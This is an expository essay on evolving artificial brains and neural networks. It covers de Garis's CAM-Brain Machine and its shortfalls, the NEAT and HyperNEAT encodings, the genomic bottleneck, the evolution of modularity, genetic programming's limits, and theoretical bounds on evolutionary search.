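To score a module, the machine converts the module's stream of 1s and 0s into a curve. Each 1 adds a pulse of fixed shape, and overlapping pulses add together. If the pulse is 1, 4, 9, 5, −2, for example, two 1s in a row produce 1, 5, 13, 14, 3, −2. The machine compares the curve with an engineer's target curve, and the smaller the total gap between them, the fitter the module.

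A genetic algorithm then keeps the best modules and produces the next generation from them by crossover and mutation. A typical run used 30 to 100 modules and lasted 200 to 600 generations. De Garis expected perhaps one mutant in a hundred to be better than its parent.

The machine performed nearly all of this on 72 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can change after manufacture by loading new data. Genobyte configured them so that each of the 13,824 cells had its own small circuit and all the cells updated at once. An attached personal computer chose the parents, and the chips carried out the crossover and mutation.

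### From 69 minutes to six seconds

The largest runs tested 100 modules in each of 600 generations, which makes 60,000 evaluations. Each evaluation took up to 1,000 updates of every cell:

13,824 cells × 1,000 updates × 60,000 evaluations ≈ 829 billion cell updates

The group's previous machine, the CAM-8 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made 200 million cell updates per second, so it needed 69 minutes to evolve one module. At that rate, evolving 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days of continuous running. The CAM-Brain Machine made between 114 and 152 billion updates per second, depending on its clock setting. The table uses 130 billion, the figure the group gave in 2001.

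| Task | Cell updates | Time on the CAM-8 | Time on the CAM-Brain Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module, 10,000 evaluations | 138 billion | 11.5 minutes | 1.1 seconds |
| One module, 60,000 evaluations | 829 billion | 69 minutes | 6.4 seconds |
| 64,000 modules, 60,000 evaluations each | 53,000 trillion | 8.4 years | 4.7 days |

The first row explains the group's frequent claim that the machine evolved a module "in about a second", which holds for the smaller runs.

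De Garis had counted on such an improvement from the beginning, because his timetable relied on Moore's law. In 1995 he expected to evolve networks of a thousand neurons within a year or so, a million within five years and a billion by 2001. He assumed that the speed and density of electronic components would each double every two years, and so increase 16-fold over eight years. A machine of 2001 would then make 200 million × 16 × 16, or about 51 billion, updates per second.

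The machine that Genobyte built was more than twice as fast as de Garis had forecast, although its cells were simpler than those he had in mind. At 6.4 seconds per module, it could have evolved a million modules of a thousand neurons each, a billion neurons in total, in 74 days, so the speed of evolution did not prevent the project from reaching its target.

It nonetheless fell far short of the planned billion neurons. In December 1997 de Garis still wrote on his website that he expected to reach that number on time, as Broderick noted in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains* (1997). A year later the planned maximum was 32,768 modules with 37.7 million neurons, and by 2001 it was 64,000 modules with 75 million. These figures are the number of neurons the machine could hold and update, not the size of any brain the group had assembled.

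### What evolved

De Garis and his colleagues tested the model in software before the machine arrived, and evolved a series of single modules.

| Module | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | Produce a wave with three full cycles | Followed the target curve closely |
| Halver | Receive a steady input of 600 or 400 and output half of it | Settled near 300 and 200 |
| Exclusive-or | Output 1s when exactly one of two inputs is on | 240 of 256 digits correct after about 20 generations |
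| Timer | Output thirty 0s, twenty 1s, then twenty 0s | Perfect after about 150 generations, or about 50 with more neurons |
| Longer timer | Switch between 0s and 1s four times | 95.7% of the maximum score |
| Pattern detector | Respond to a signal that repeats every 6 ticks but not to one that repeats every 10 | 48 more 1s for the right signal over 90 ticks |

These circuits evolved surprisingly quickly, given that a genome of 91,008 digits has an enormous number of possible values. De Garis and colleagues suggested that so many different circuits could do each task that the search soon found one. This explanation is plausible for a timer, but it gives little reason to expect the same speed on tasks that few circuits can do.

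They were proudest of a module that responded to a line moving across a grid of 12 × 12 input neurons. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had won a Nobel Prize for work that included discovering cells in a cat's brain that respond to lines at particular angles and speeds. The evolved module produced 35 more 1s for the moving line than for random dots. In both cases 12 input neurons fired at every tick, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But the fitness test never presented lines at other angles or speeds, so the result does not show that the module could distinguish one line from another, as the cat's cells do.

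The group could not settle the question by inspecting the circuit, because "we have no idea how the circuit does what it does". (Adrian Thompson's evolved chip, from the same decade, was similarly hard to explain.) De Garis had already conceded that such black boxes may be poor science, and the group accepted this in exchange for superior engineering. But not understanding a circuit also hurts the engineering, because tests on particular inputs are then the only evidence of how it will behave.

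McLennan (1999), in *Building Artificial Brains*, a paper for a seminar taught by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, thought the group gave up too quickly on understanding evolved circuits. The machine's users knew the position and type of every cell in a module and could in principle record every signal, so an analyst could study an evolved circuit far more thoroughly than a biologist can study a living brain. McLennan expected that someone would find a way to do this analysis by computer.

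Movement was harder to evolve than signal processing. A physical kitten could not try out 60,000 controllers in any reasonable time, and McLennan noted that a human judge could not have seen the typical 1% improvement between generations. The group therefore turned to a simulated kitten, but the simulator ran on an ordinary personal computer and was also too slow. They then used a cruder body made of blocks and wrote approximate starting genomes by hand. By March 1999 the block kitten could walk, veer left, bow and stretch, but the physical kitten did not exist. The machine's speed helped little because most of the time was spent simulating the body.

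The first tests on the machine itself came in 2001, eight years into the project, and covered only individual modules. *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (de Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001) reported that the machine completed a run of 100 generations with a population of 100 in a few seconds. *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (de Garis, de Penning and colleagues, 2001) called it essential that single modules evolve well enough before anyone builds a brain from them. The researchers already knew that a module's abilities were limited. *Initial Evolution Results on CAM-Brain Machines (CBMs)* (de Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001) cites a 2000 paper on building systems with unlimited capacities from modules with "limited evolvable capacities".

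### The work left to people

Under the plan, people called "evolutionary engineers" would write a fitness test for each of up to 64,000 modules, and "brain architects" would then connect the modules by hand. In a February 2000 e-mail, de Garis (2000) called assembling the modules his biggest challenge. He thought the work would need several dozen engineers and several architects.

Fifty engineers who each specified one module per working day would need 1,280 working days, or about five years, to specify 64,000 modules. The machine could evolve that many in less than five days, so doubling its speed would save only two or three days. Genobyte's hardware had removed the bottleneck in evolving modules, and design now took up nearly all the time.

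De Garis had anticipated this in 1996, when he asked what anyone would want to do with a billion evolved neurons, or even a thousand. He proposed building the tool first and then playing with it. Two years later his group predicted that once the machine arrived, the bottleneck would be "human creativity lag".

One first project the group suggested, recognising handwritten capital letters, shows what the design work involved. An engineer would evolve one module for each feature, such as three lines meeting at the middle of the left-hand side, which would suggest an A, E, F, H or P. Other modules would combine the features, and a final group would pick the letter with the strongest signal. Evolution would supply each part, but the engineer would already have to know which features distinguish the letters and how to combine them. People can work this out for the alphabet, but nobody could write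 a similar list of parts for holding a conversation or making a plan, both of which a general intelligence would have to do.

Complexity independence therefore applied only within a module. McLennan pointed out in 1999 that the group considered a single module of about a thousand neurons beyond human design, yet expected people to design the architecture for 32,000 of them. He found it odd that nobody seemed to have considered evolving the architecture too. In 1996 de Garis had in fact mentioned evolving the connections between modules, but by 2001 his group assigned that task to people.

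Evolving the connections would have required scoring the behaviour of the whole brain, which is much slower. If each candidate had to take de Garis's own test, half an hour in front of an audience, 60,000 evaluations would take 3.4 years. A simulated audience would be faster, but someone would first have to program it to respond to what people find amusing.

Writing tests for single modules was also difficult, and *Hugo de Garis*, an admiring profile, describes this as the machine's main limitation. An engineer had to specify the correct output for every input. This suits a timer, but the profile points out that learning to deal with other minds can't be specified that way. A module that passed its own test might also fail when its inputs came from thousands of other modules rather than an engineer's file. The developers admitted to Bioprocess Online (1999) that they couldn't predict exactly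 how the brain would perform once linked to the kitten.

### Bankruptcy and its explanation

De Garis moved in 2000 to Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the four machines Genobyte built. The writer Damien Broderick (2002) reposted de Garis's account of what followed in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*.

The machine cost half a million dollars and arrived in the summer of 2000. Starlab's building had inadequate air conditioning, and the power often failed when someone turned the machine on. According to de Garis, it worked well after the laboratory moved to a larger building, but Starlab had not paid the full price, and the machine's builder eventually switched it off over the internet. De Garis hoped a loan would settle the debt, but Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001. He had seen the machine running for only about a month and remembered it as "breath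 taking".

He blamed the failure on Starlab's chief executive and the builder, and maintained that the basic idea "remains very valid". This is his side of a bitter dispute in which he had $100,000 of his own money at stake. But his account broadly fits the rest of the record, and the profile had already mentioned serious funding problems at Starlab while the project was still running.

His defence is partly right. The group never assembled thousands of evolved modules into a brain, so the project did not show that such a brain would fail. The laboratory's bankruptcy is not evidence about whether evolution can build minds, and a month is too short to test an architecture of any size.

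The lack of an architecture is harder to blame on Starlab. In January 1999, while still at ATR, de Garis told Bashor that his task for the year was to devise brain architectures, starting with one module and working up through 10 and 50 to 32,000. He later wrote for Times Higher Education that creating an architecture was the challenge for 2000. The task had slipped by a year before Starlab's machine was delivered. More money would certainly have helped, since it could have paid for the dozens of engineers he wanted, but those engineers would have supplied the human design that evolution was supposed to make unnecessary.

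Building systems of ten, a hundred and a thousand modules would have been a much better test. If the effort of designing each system had grown more slowly than its abilities, there would have been a case for continuing to 64,000 modules. Evolution would have contributed little if each system had taken as much work as programming the same behaviour directly. De Garis had planned to build up in this way, but the project ended before it produced such a comparison.

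He tried again in China with a four-year grant of 3 million yuan, starting in 2008, to build the country's first artificial brain. The plan at the time was for about 15,000 modules to control hundreds of a robot's behaviours. The modules were to evolve one at a time on a $1,500 board, which was far cheaper than the earlier equipment and some fifty times faster than an ordinary computer. *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011) again described evolving modules individually and then connecting them, which left the design problem unchanged.

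De Garis expected better hardware to make the idea work. After Starlab collapsed he wrote "thank god for Moore's law", since he would have needed a new machine every five years anyway. When he moved to Utah State University in 2001, he said he would continue his work on artificial brains for twenty years, as long as he expected Moore's law to hold, according to KurzweilAI's *AI researcher Hugo de Garis joins Utah State University Computer Science department* (2001). Faster chips would help with simulating bodies and scoring whole brains, which the CAM-Brain Machine did not speed up enough, but they would not provide the fitness tests or the architecture.

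### Would quantum computers replace evolution?

By 2002 de Garis also believed that quantum computing would make evolutionary algorithms redundant. In the account that Broderick reposted, de Garis argued that an ordinary computer can test only one genome at a time. There are 2ᴺ possible genomes with N binary digits, too many to test, so evolution samples a few. A quantum computer could process all 2ᴺ at once, which would make the best genome available without evolution.

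The first part of this is correct in a sense. A quantum computer can hold all the genomes in a superposition, a single combined state, and calculate all their scores in one operation. But measuring that state returns only one genome and its score, at random, which is no better than guessing with an ordinary computer.

To improve on guessing, the quantum computer has to increase the probability of a good result before the measurement, which takes many steps. Lov Grover published the standard method in 1996. If a fraction p of all genomes is good enough, guessing takes about 1/p attempts and Grover's method takes about 1/√p steps. Other researchers proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can use the fitness test only by running it. The number of steps still grows exponentially with genome length when good genomes are rare.

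Finding a string of a hundred 1s by guessing would take 10³⁰ attempts, which Grover's method would cut to about 10¹⁵ steps. A simple evolutionary algorithm that gives credit for each correct digit needs only about a thousand tests on an ordinary computer because, unlike Grover's method, it uses partly correct answers.

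## What the genome encodes

The encoding is the rule that turns a genome into a working system. It determines which systems evolution can build and which of them are one mutation apart.

Suppose a genome stores the speed setting of a motor as a four-digit binary number. The current setting is 7, the best is 8, and settings score higher the closer they are to 8. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so moving from 7 to 8 takes four flips at once, and any single flip gives a worse setting. In Gray code, another way of writing numbers in binary, neighbouring numbers always differ by one digit, so 7 is 0100, 8 is 1100, and one flip is enough. Both encodings can express every setting from 0 to 15, and the fitness function is the same, but a search that flips one digit at a time and accepts only improvements gets stuck at 7 in ordinary binary.

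### Listing every connection

The most obvious genome for a neural network is a list of its connections and their strengths. This is called a direct encoding because each gene describes one connection in the finished network. The best-known method that uses a direct encoding is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves a network's wiring and connection strengths together (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002).

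Crossover between two such lists can easily produce children that lack an ability both parents had. Suppose two networks each solve a task with three internal neurons that do jobs A, B and C, but one genome lists them in the order A, B, C and the other in the order C, B, A. Cutting both lists after the first neuron and swapping the tails produces A, B, A, which lacks C, and C, B, C, which lacks A.

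NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks, gives each new connection a serial number, called its innovation number, when it first appears. According to *NEAT and HyperNEAT based Design for Soft Actuator Controllers* (2025), each connection's gene also records where the connection starts and ends, its strength and whether it is switched on. Offspring inherit the innovation numbers, so the algorithm can match up the genes of two genomes even when their lengths differ.

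| Innovation number | Strength in parent A | Strength in parent B | Strength in the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 or 0.7 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 or −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | none | none |
| 4 | none | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | none | none |
| 6 | none | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For genes that both parents have, NEAT picks one parent's version at random or averages the two. The child takes all other genes from the fitter parent (*Towards Obstacle-Avoiding Control of Planar Snake Robots Exploring Neuro-Evolution of Augmenting Topologies*, 2025). Unmatched genes are "disjoint" if their numbers fall within the range that both parents cover (here 3, 4 and 5) and "excess" if their numbers fall beyond it (here 6).

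NEAT starts with networks that have only inputs and outputs, and mutations gradually add neurons and connections. A new neuron usually lowers the score at first, because evolution has not yet adjusted the strengths around it, and ordinary selection would soon eliminate it. NEAT therefore divides the population into species according to how much their genomes differ:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

Here E and D are the numbers of excess and disjoint genes, N is the length of the longer genome, W is the average difference in strength between matching genes, and the engineer chooses the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃. Networks compete mainly within their own species, which gives a new structure time to improve. (Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures with NEAT, did without species. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the visitors' varied aims kept the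 population diverse.)

A direct encoding fails when the network gets large. A fully connected network of N neurons has about N² connections, so a thousand neurons need a million genes and a million neurons need a trillion. The genome also has no way to reuse a circuit. One that detects vertical lines in one corner of an image has to evolve again for every other part of the image. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, concluded that direct encodings scale poorly with system complexity and noted that no organism uses one.

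Engineers still use NEAT, and *TensorNEAT* (2025) describes a library that runs it on graphics processors. But NEAT's recent uses include steering snake-like robots and controlling soft actuators, tasks that need far smaller networks than a general intelligence probably would.

### Encoding a pattern

In an indirect encoding, the genome contains rules for building the network, and one rule can determine many connections. For example, if a growth rule makes every cell divide into two identical copies, ten rounds turn one cell into 1,024, and a mutation in the original cell's description changes all of them. The CAM-Brain genome also contained growth instructions, but it had separate digits for each cell, so larger modules needed longer genomes.

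HyperNEAT omits growth and encodes the finished pattern. Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009) used it to evolve networks for gathering food and telling visual patterns apart. The engineer first places the large network's neurons at points on a grid. NEAT then evolves a small network, a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes the coordinates of two neurons and gives the strength of the connection between them:

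w = f(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

The computer evaluates f for every pair of neurons, omits connections whose strength is close to zero, and tests the resulting large network. The large network's score determines whether the small network reproduces.

This makes regular structures easy to find. If f depends only on the differences x₂ − x₁ and y₂ − y₁, every neuron has the same pattern of connections around it, so a line detector that evolves once is repeated across the image. If f ignores the sign of the x coordinates, the left half of the network mirrors the right.

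The genome also doesn't grow with the network. Connecting one 10 × 10 grid to another takes up to 10,000 connections, and connecting two 100 × 100 grids takes up to 100 million, but the same f can generate both. Stanley and his co-authors evolved visual networks with over eight million connections. *Hyperneat*, a review of the method's first five years, notes that engineers can change a network's resolution even after training it.

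However, the genome does not set these eight million connections independently. A small f can produce only networks with a simple pattern, and a task that needs many exceptions to the pattern needs a larger f, which is harder to evolve. A single mutation to f can also change every connection, so it is difficult to correct one part of the network without disturbing the rest.

### The genome cannot list the brain

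The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four values, which is two bits of information, so the genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

Zador (2019) compared this capacity with the brain's wiring. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in total. Naming the target of one synapse means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A full list would therefore take:

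10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if the genome encoded nothing but the brain. *Lost in translation* used a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse, and the list was still about 17,000 times too long.

Very small brains are an exception. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which pairs are connected needs only 302², or about 91,000, bits. The worm's genome holds about 200 million bits, enough to list every connection, and the wiring is largely the same in each worm of an inbred strain.

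The human genome must contain compressed rules for wiring the brain, a constraint Zador called the "genomic bottleneck". He argued that these rules account for most animal behaviour, since colts can walk within hours of birth and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Zador also suggested that the bottleneck is useful, because a genome too small to record every detail may favour general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. He pointed out that a lungfish genome is more than 40 times as large as ours, so evolution could have given humans a larger one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a genome 40 times as large as ours would be about 15,000 times too small to list the connections in a human brain.

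The size of the human genome sets an upper bound of 6 billion bits on the genetic part of a design for human intelligence. This is encouraging for evolutionary engineers because a list of synapses would be far longer. But a suitable genome may still be hard to find, since there are 2^6,000,000,000 genomes of that length. The bound also excludes everything a person learns after birth and the cell machinery that reads the genome.

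### Experiments with a bottleneck

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by compressing a large artificial "phenotype" network into a small "genomic" network that generates it. As in HyperNEAT, the small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

The procedure trains the large network briefly on a task, trains the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, and uses the small network's approximation as the large network's new starting point. For handwritten digits, the group repeated this 500 times, then measured how well the large network performed with the connection strengths the small one had generated, before any further training.

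| Task | Compression | Performance before further training | Performance of the ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |

At 322-fold compression, 1,973 parameters generated a network with 636,010. Networks that played two video games kept nearly all their performance under much stronger compression.

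The evidence that compression produces more general knowledge was mixed. Starting from the small network trained on digits made learning to classify pictures of clothing somewhat slower than starting from random. On the photographs, the compressed network started at a higher level but learned no faster. Reusing only the earliest layers worked better. When the group moved the first layer from the photograph task to house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. In a simulated running task, ordinary training often produced cheetahs that slid along on their chins or backs. Cheetahs controlled by the compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster when the group increased gravity by 50%.

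These results support indirect encoding, but not the use of evolution to find the code. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both networks because it was more efficient than evolution, which they called "a relatively slow and inefficient algorithm". Their procedure also copies what the large network learns back into the genome, which natural selection cannot do.

More recent work has the same limitation. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) builds networks that report whether the number of 1s among the last n digits is odd or even. Training starts with one module for n = 2 and adds a copy of it for each larger n. Earlier work had shown that copying the connections between modules fails, so a small network generates those connections instead.

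With 80 neurons per module, a network that handles every n up to 40 has 38 links between modules, containing 38 × 80², or about 243,000, connection strengths. Direct training has to set all of them, while the small network hardly grows with n. The generated networks also tolerated random changes to those connections better than directly trained ones when the modules had fewer than 60 neurons. But Hamidi and colleagues changed the finished connections, not the small network that serves as the genome, so the test doesn't show that mutations would be harmless. They also trained the small network by gradient descent.

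### Why modules evolve

A genome can describe a good system and still be hard to improve. Evolvability is how readily small changes to a genome yield useful changes in the system, and it depends partly on modularity. A modular network consists of clusters of neurons with many connections inside each cluster and few between them. A mutation that alters one cluster is therefore less likely to damage the others.

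Selection does not directly reward modularity, because a non-modular network that solves the current task scores as well as a modular one. Modularity may evolve because environments keep changing in ways that recombine the same subproblems. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested a simpler explanation, that modules evolve because connections take resources to build and maintain.

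They evolved small networks that took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to indicate whether there was an object on both sides. In one version, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured shorter total wiring, but the algorithm considered wiring length only 25% of the time, so that accuracy mattered more. Each version had 50 runs, with 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations in each run.

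| Measure (medians, except the second row) | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy of the best network | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

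Q measures how many more connections lie within modules than chance would produce. The last two rows give the time that networks already performing perfectly took to master a new task. Penalizing connections therefore made the networks adapt about twenty times faster, although the fitness function did not reward adaptability.

Two controls support the explanation. Replacing the connection cost with a random number did not produce the benefit, so the benefit didn't come from just adding a second objective. Networks also did not become modular when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) later found that connection costs also lead to modules arranged in a hierarchy. This hierarchy made networks adapt faster, even after the researchers accounted for modularity.

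The networks were small, with at most 23 neurons including the inputs, and the tasks suited modules because each new task combined the same two subproblems in a different way. The experiment shows that engineers can easily obtain evolvability when a problem has separable parts, but it leaves open whether general intelligence has such parts and whether evolution with a connection cost would find them in a network with billions of neurons.

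### Breeding programs

In genetic programming, the genome is usually a tree that the computer runs as a program. Each branching point is an operation, and each leaf is a number or a variable. Crossover swaps a branch from one parent with a branch from the other.

Suppose the target is x² + x + 1, and the score is the total error at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The parents are (x × x) + 3 and (x + 1) − (2 × x). Crossover swaps the 3 in the first parent for the branch (x + 1) in the second.

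| Program | Values at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1, 3, 7, 13 | 0 |
| First parent: (x × x) + 3 | 3, 4, 7, 12 | 4 |
| Second parent: (x + 1) − (2 × x) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | 26 |
| First child: (x × x) + (x + 1) | 1, 3, 7, 13 | 0 |
| Second child: 3 − (2 × x) | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 28 |

The first child is perfect, but only because the branch was inserted in the right place. If (x + 1) had replaced the first x instead, the child would have been ((x + 1) × x) + 3, with an error of 8, twice that of the parent. A piece of code has no fixed value, because its effect depends on the code around it. In arithmetic, every swap gives a program that runs, since every branch gives a number, but programs with loops and memory break much more easily.

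Evolved programs also tend to grow without getting better, a problem called bloat. Adding 0 × (some long expression) to a program leaves its output unchanged, so selection doesn't remove it. Such code can even help the program's descendants survive. If 90% of a program's branches have no effect, roughly nine in ten crossovers do no harm, so its offspring keep the parent's score more often than those of a compact program. Over many generations the population fills with useless code, which takes longer to run and makes useful changes rarer. Engineers limit the size of programs or subtract points for length, much as Clune and colleagues penalized connections, but too strict a limit can also eliminate code that would have become useful later.

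### The missing software

The computer scientist John Koza established genetic programming in the 1990s and argued that natural selection could program computers. He collected what he called "human-competitive" results, such as evolved designs that matched patented inventions. Many were electrical circuits, controllers or antennas, which a simulator can score precisely. In 2010, he reported that one run on a 1,000-node computer took 28.8 days and produced two patentable inventions. He also reported that such results had become more intricate as computers got faster.

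These were real achievements in design, but Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, found no case in which evolution had written non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He defined non-trivial software as a program that would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write. The program could use standard software libraries but could not start from an existing version.

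One system, whose developers said it could generate complete programs, took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and 6,057,200 to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". Yampolskiy thought "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a better title for the paper about it. That is slightly unfair, since guessing the 17-character sentence from random letters and spaces would take about 10²⁴ attempts, but a person could write the program in a minute. Yampolskiy also quoted a literature review that found at most two nested loops in any evolved program.

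He considered six explanations.

| Possible explanation | Yampolskiy's assessment |
|---|---|
| Researchers programmed the algorithms incorrectly | Highly unlikely, given that thousands of them have tried |
| The algorithms leave out something important in natural evolution | Critics who believe this should specify it and simulate it |
| The simulated environments or fitness functions are too simple | Probably wrong, because the internet and virtual worlds are complex |
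| Computers are not powerful enough | Very likely |
| Software is unsuited to evolution | Possible, but the original goals of genetic programming would then be unattainable |
| Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete | An extraordinary claim, to consider only after ruling out the rest |

Yampolskiy supported the fourth explanation with estimates of the computation that natural evolution used. His reasons for doubting some of the others are weak. The complexity of the internet is irrelevant to an experiment whose fitness function only checks whether a program prints "hi". He also argued that if software were unsuited to evolution, the accepted explanation of the origin of species would be wrong, because animals are solutions to problems just as programs are. This doesn't follow, because DNA and source code are different encodings. A mutation in DNA often has little or no effect, whereas a random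 change to source code often stops the program from running. Yampolskiy comes close to accepting this when he concludes that the failure is due to the space of working programs being very large and having gaps between them.

His "from scratch" rule is appropriate for the question of general intelligence, unless the engineers already have a working mind to improve. Researchers in the field could still object to the rule because it excludes genetic improvement, which uses evolution to repair or speed up software people have already written, and because natural evolution also works by modifying organisms that already function.

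Hannun agreed that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to machine learning, and thought that the encodings, fitness functions and methods of reproduction chosen by people might be responsible. He proposed letting evolution change these too, as it did in nature. This could help with fragile code, but it adds a second search, and it would need to beat a hand-made encoding with the same amount of computation.

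Since Yampolskiy wrote, researchers have had more success evolving programs by using large language models to write the changes. A model trained on human code can fit a change to the surrounding program, which random crossover cannot do, so this success is not evidence that blind variation can write software.

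## How fast variation and selection can search

A good encoding puts useful changes within reach of a single mutation, but the search still has to find them among the harmful ones. How long this takes depends mostly on the fitness landscape, which is the score of every possible genome.

Theorists usually start with the simplest evolutionary algorithm they can analyse. It keeps one string of n binary digits. At each step it copies the string, flips each digit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

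Suppose that every correct digit earns a point and k digits are still wrong. The copy improves if mutation flips one wrong digit and leaves all the others alone. The chance that n − 1 digits stay the same is about 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718, so the chance of such an improvement is about k/(en) and the average wait is at most about en/k steps. Adding the waits from k = n down to k = 1 gives:

en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ en ln n

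For 100 digits, this is 2.718 × 100 × 4.605, or about 1,250 steps. (The true average is a little under 1,100, partly because a random starting string already has about half its digits right.)

If only the fully correct string gets a score, the search is no better than guessing and takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps for a string of n binary digits. For 100 digits, a computer testing a billion strings per second would need 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

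Many landscapes lie between these extremes.

| What the score rewards | Approximate steps | Steps for 100 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Every correct digit | en ln n | 1,250 |
| Only the unbroken run of correct digits from the left | 0.86n² | 8,600 |
| Every correct digit, but the last two corrections lower the score unless they happen together | en² | 27,000 |
| The same, but with the last five corrections | en⁵ | 27 billion |
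| Only the complete string | 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The third and fourth rows describe valleys in the landscape, which the search can cross only in one jump. Each extra digit in the jump multiplies the cost by n, so a valley that a short genome crosses easily can stop a long one. (A deceptive score, which rises as the string moves away from the goal, can be even worse than no guidance.)

### What a population learns in a generation

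In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay estimated how quickly a population can accumulate good digits in its genomes. In his model, each genome has G binary digits, and its fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles by reproducing, and the fitter half survives.

Without recombination, the population gains at most about one good digit per generation, however long the genome is. All new variation comes from mutation, and once most digits are good, most mutations are harmful. A higher mutation rate adds variety but also lowers average fitness, so it doesn't help.

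With recombination, a population whose genomes have G digits gains on the order of √G good digits per generation. If two unrelated parents each have 50 good digits out of 100, they differ in about 50 places, and a child inherits each of those digits from one parent or the other at random. The children average 50 good digits, but their totals typically vary by about 3.5 either way. Keeping the better half of the children raises the average by nearly three digits. With 10,000 digits, the same process raises it by nearly thirty. Crossover creates this variation without lowering the average, which mutation can't do.

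By MacKay's equations, a population that starts with half its bits good needs about 2.5√G generations to make the rest good, where G is the genome size in bits. For a genome of 6 billion bits, the capacity of the human genome, that is about 200,000 generations, compared with about 3 billion without recombination. This is a best case because each bit in the model contributes to fitness independently.

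Recombination is also less of an advantage to an engineer than to a species, because it saves many generations but the engineer has to run every test. MacKay's population needs on the order of √G members, or good digits disappear by chance. A generation that gains √G digits therefore requires about √G tests, so each test still yields no more than about one digit.

### No free lunch

No search algorithm can avoid these limits on every problem. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, averaged over all possible fitness functions, every search algorithm that never tests the same candidate twice performs equally well, including random guessing.

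For example, if four candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible fitness functions. If the first candidate scores 1, eight of these functions remain possible, and the second candidate scores 1 in four of them. The first result therefore doesn't help predict the second, so no rule for choosing the next candidate is better than any other.

The theorem allows evolution to do better than guessing on real problems. It averages over every function with equal weight, and almost all functions are noise, in which similar candidates have unrelated scores. Similar bodies, circuits and programs do have similar scores, at least to some extent. For example, a slightly longer wing usually flies about as well as the original.

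The theorem implies that an evolutionary algorithm succeeds only where its mutations suit the landscape, so nobody can defend evolutionary engineering by calling evolution a universal method that must work eventually. But the theorem applies equally to gradient descent and every other search method, so it gives no reason to prefer them to evolution.

### Evolution as a restricted form of learning

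The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which behaviours evolution could acquire in a realistic time. In *Evolvability* (2009), he described an organism as a function r that takes n features of its surroundings and gives a response of +1 or −1. An ideal function f gives the best response in each situation. The organism's performance is the average of f(x) × r(x) over the situations x it meets, so it is 1 for perfect behaviour and about 0 for random.

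Each generation produces a limited number of mutants, estimates their performance from a limited number of experiences, and selects one that does better, or at least no worse. Valiant called a class of ideal functions evolvable if some system of genomes and mutations can, with high probability, get as close as desired to any function in the class. The number of generations, mutants and experiences may grow only polynomially (like n², not 2ⁿ) with n and with the accuracy required.

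Valiant proved that rules such as "respond when features 3, 8 and 20 are all present" are evolvable when all combinations of features are equally common. Parity rules, such as "respond when an odd number of features 3, 8 and 20 are present", are not evolvable under the same condition if the rule may involve any subset of the features. Every wrong parity rule then agrees with the right one in exactly half of all situations. A rule that is wrong about one feature performs no better than one that is wrong about fifty, so selection cannot favor rules that are closer to the right one.

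Vitaly Feldman's *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) showed that a class is evolvable by this kind of evolution if and only if a learner can learn it using only estimates of how well each guess agrees with the target on average. The learner never sees an individual example with its correct answer.

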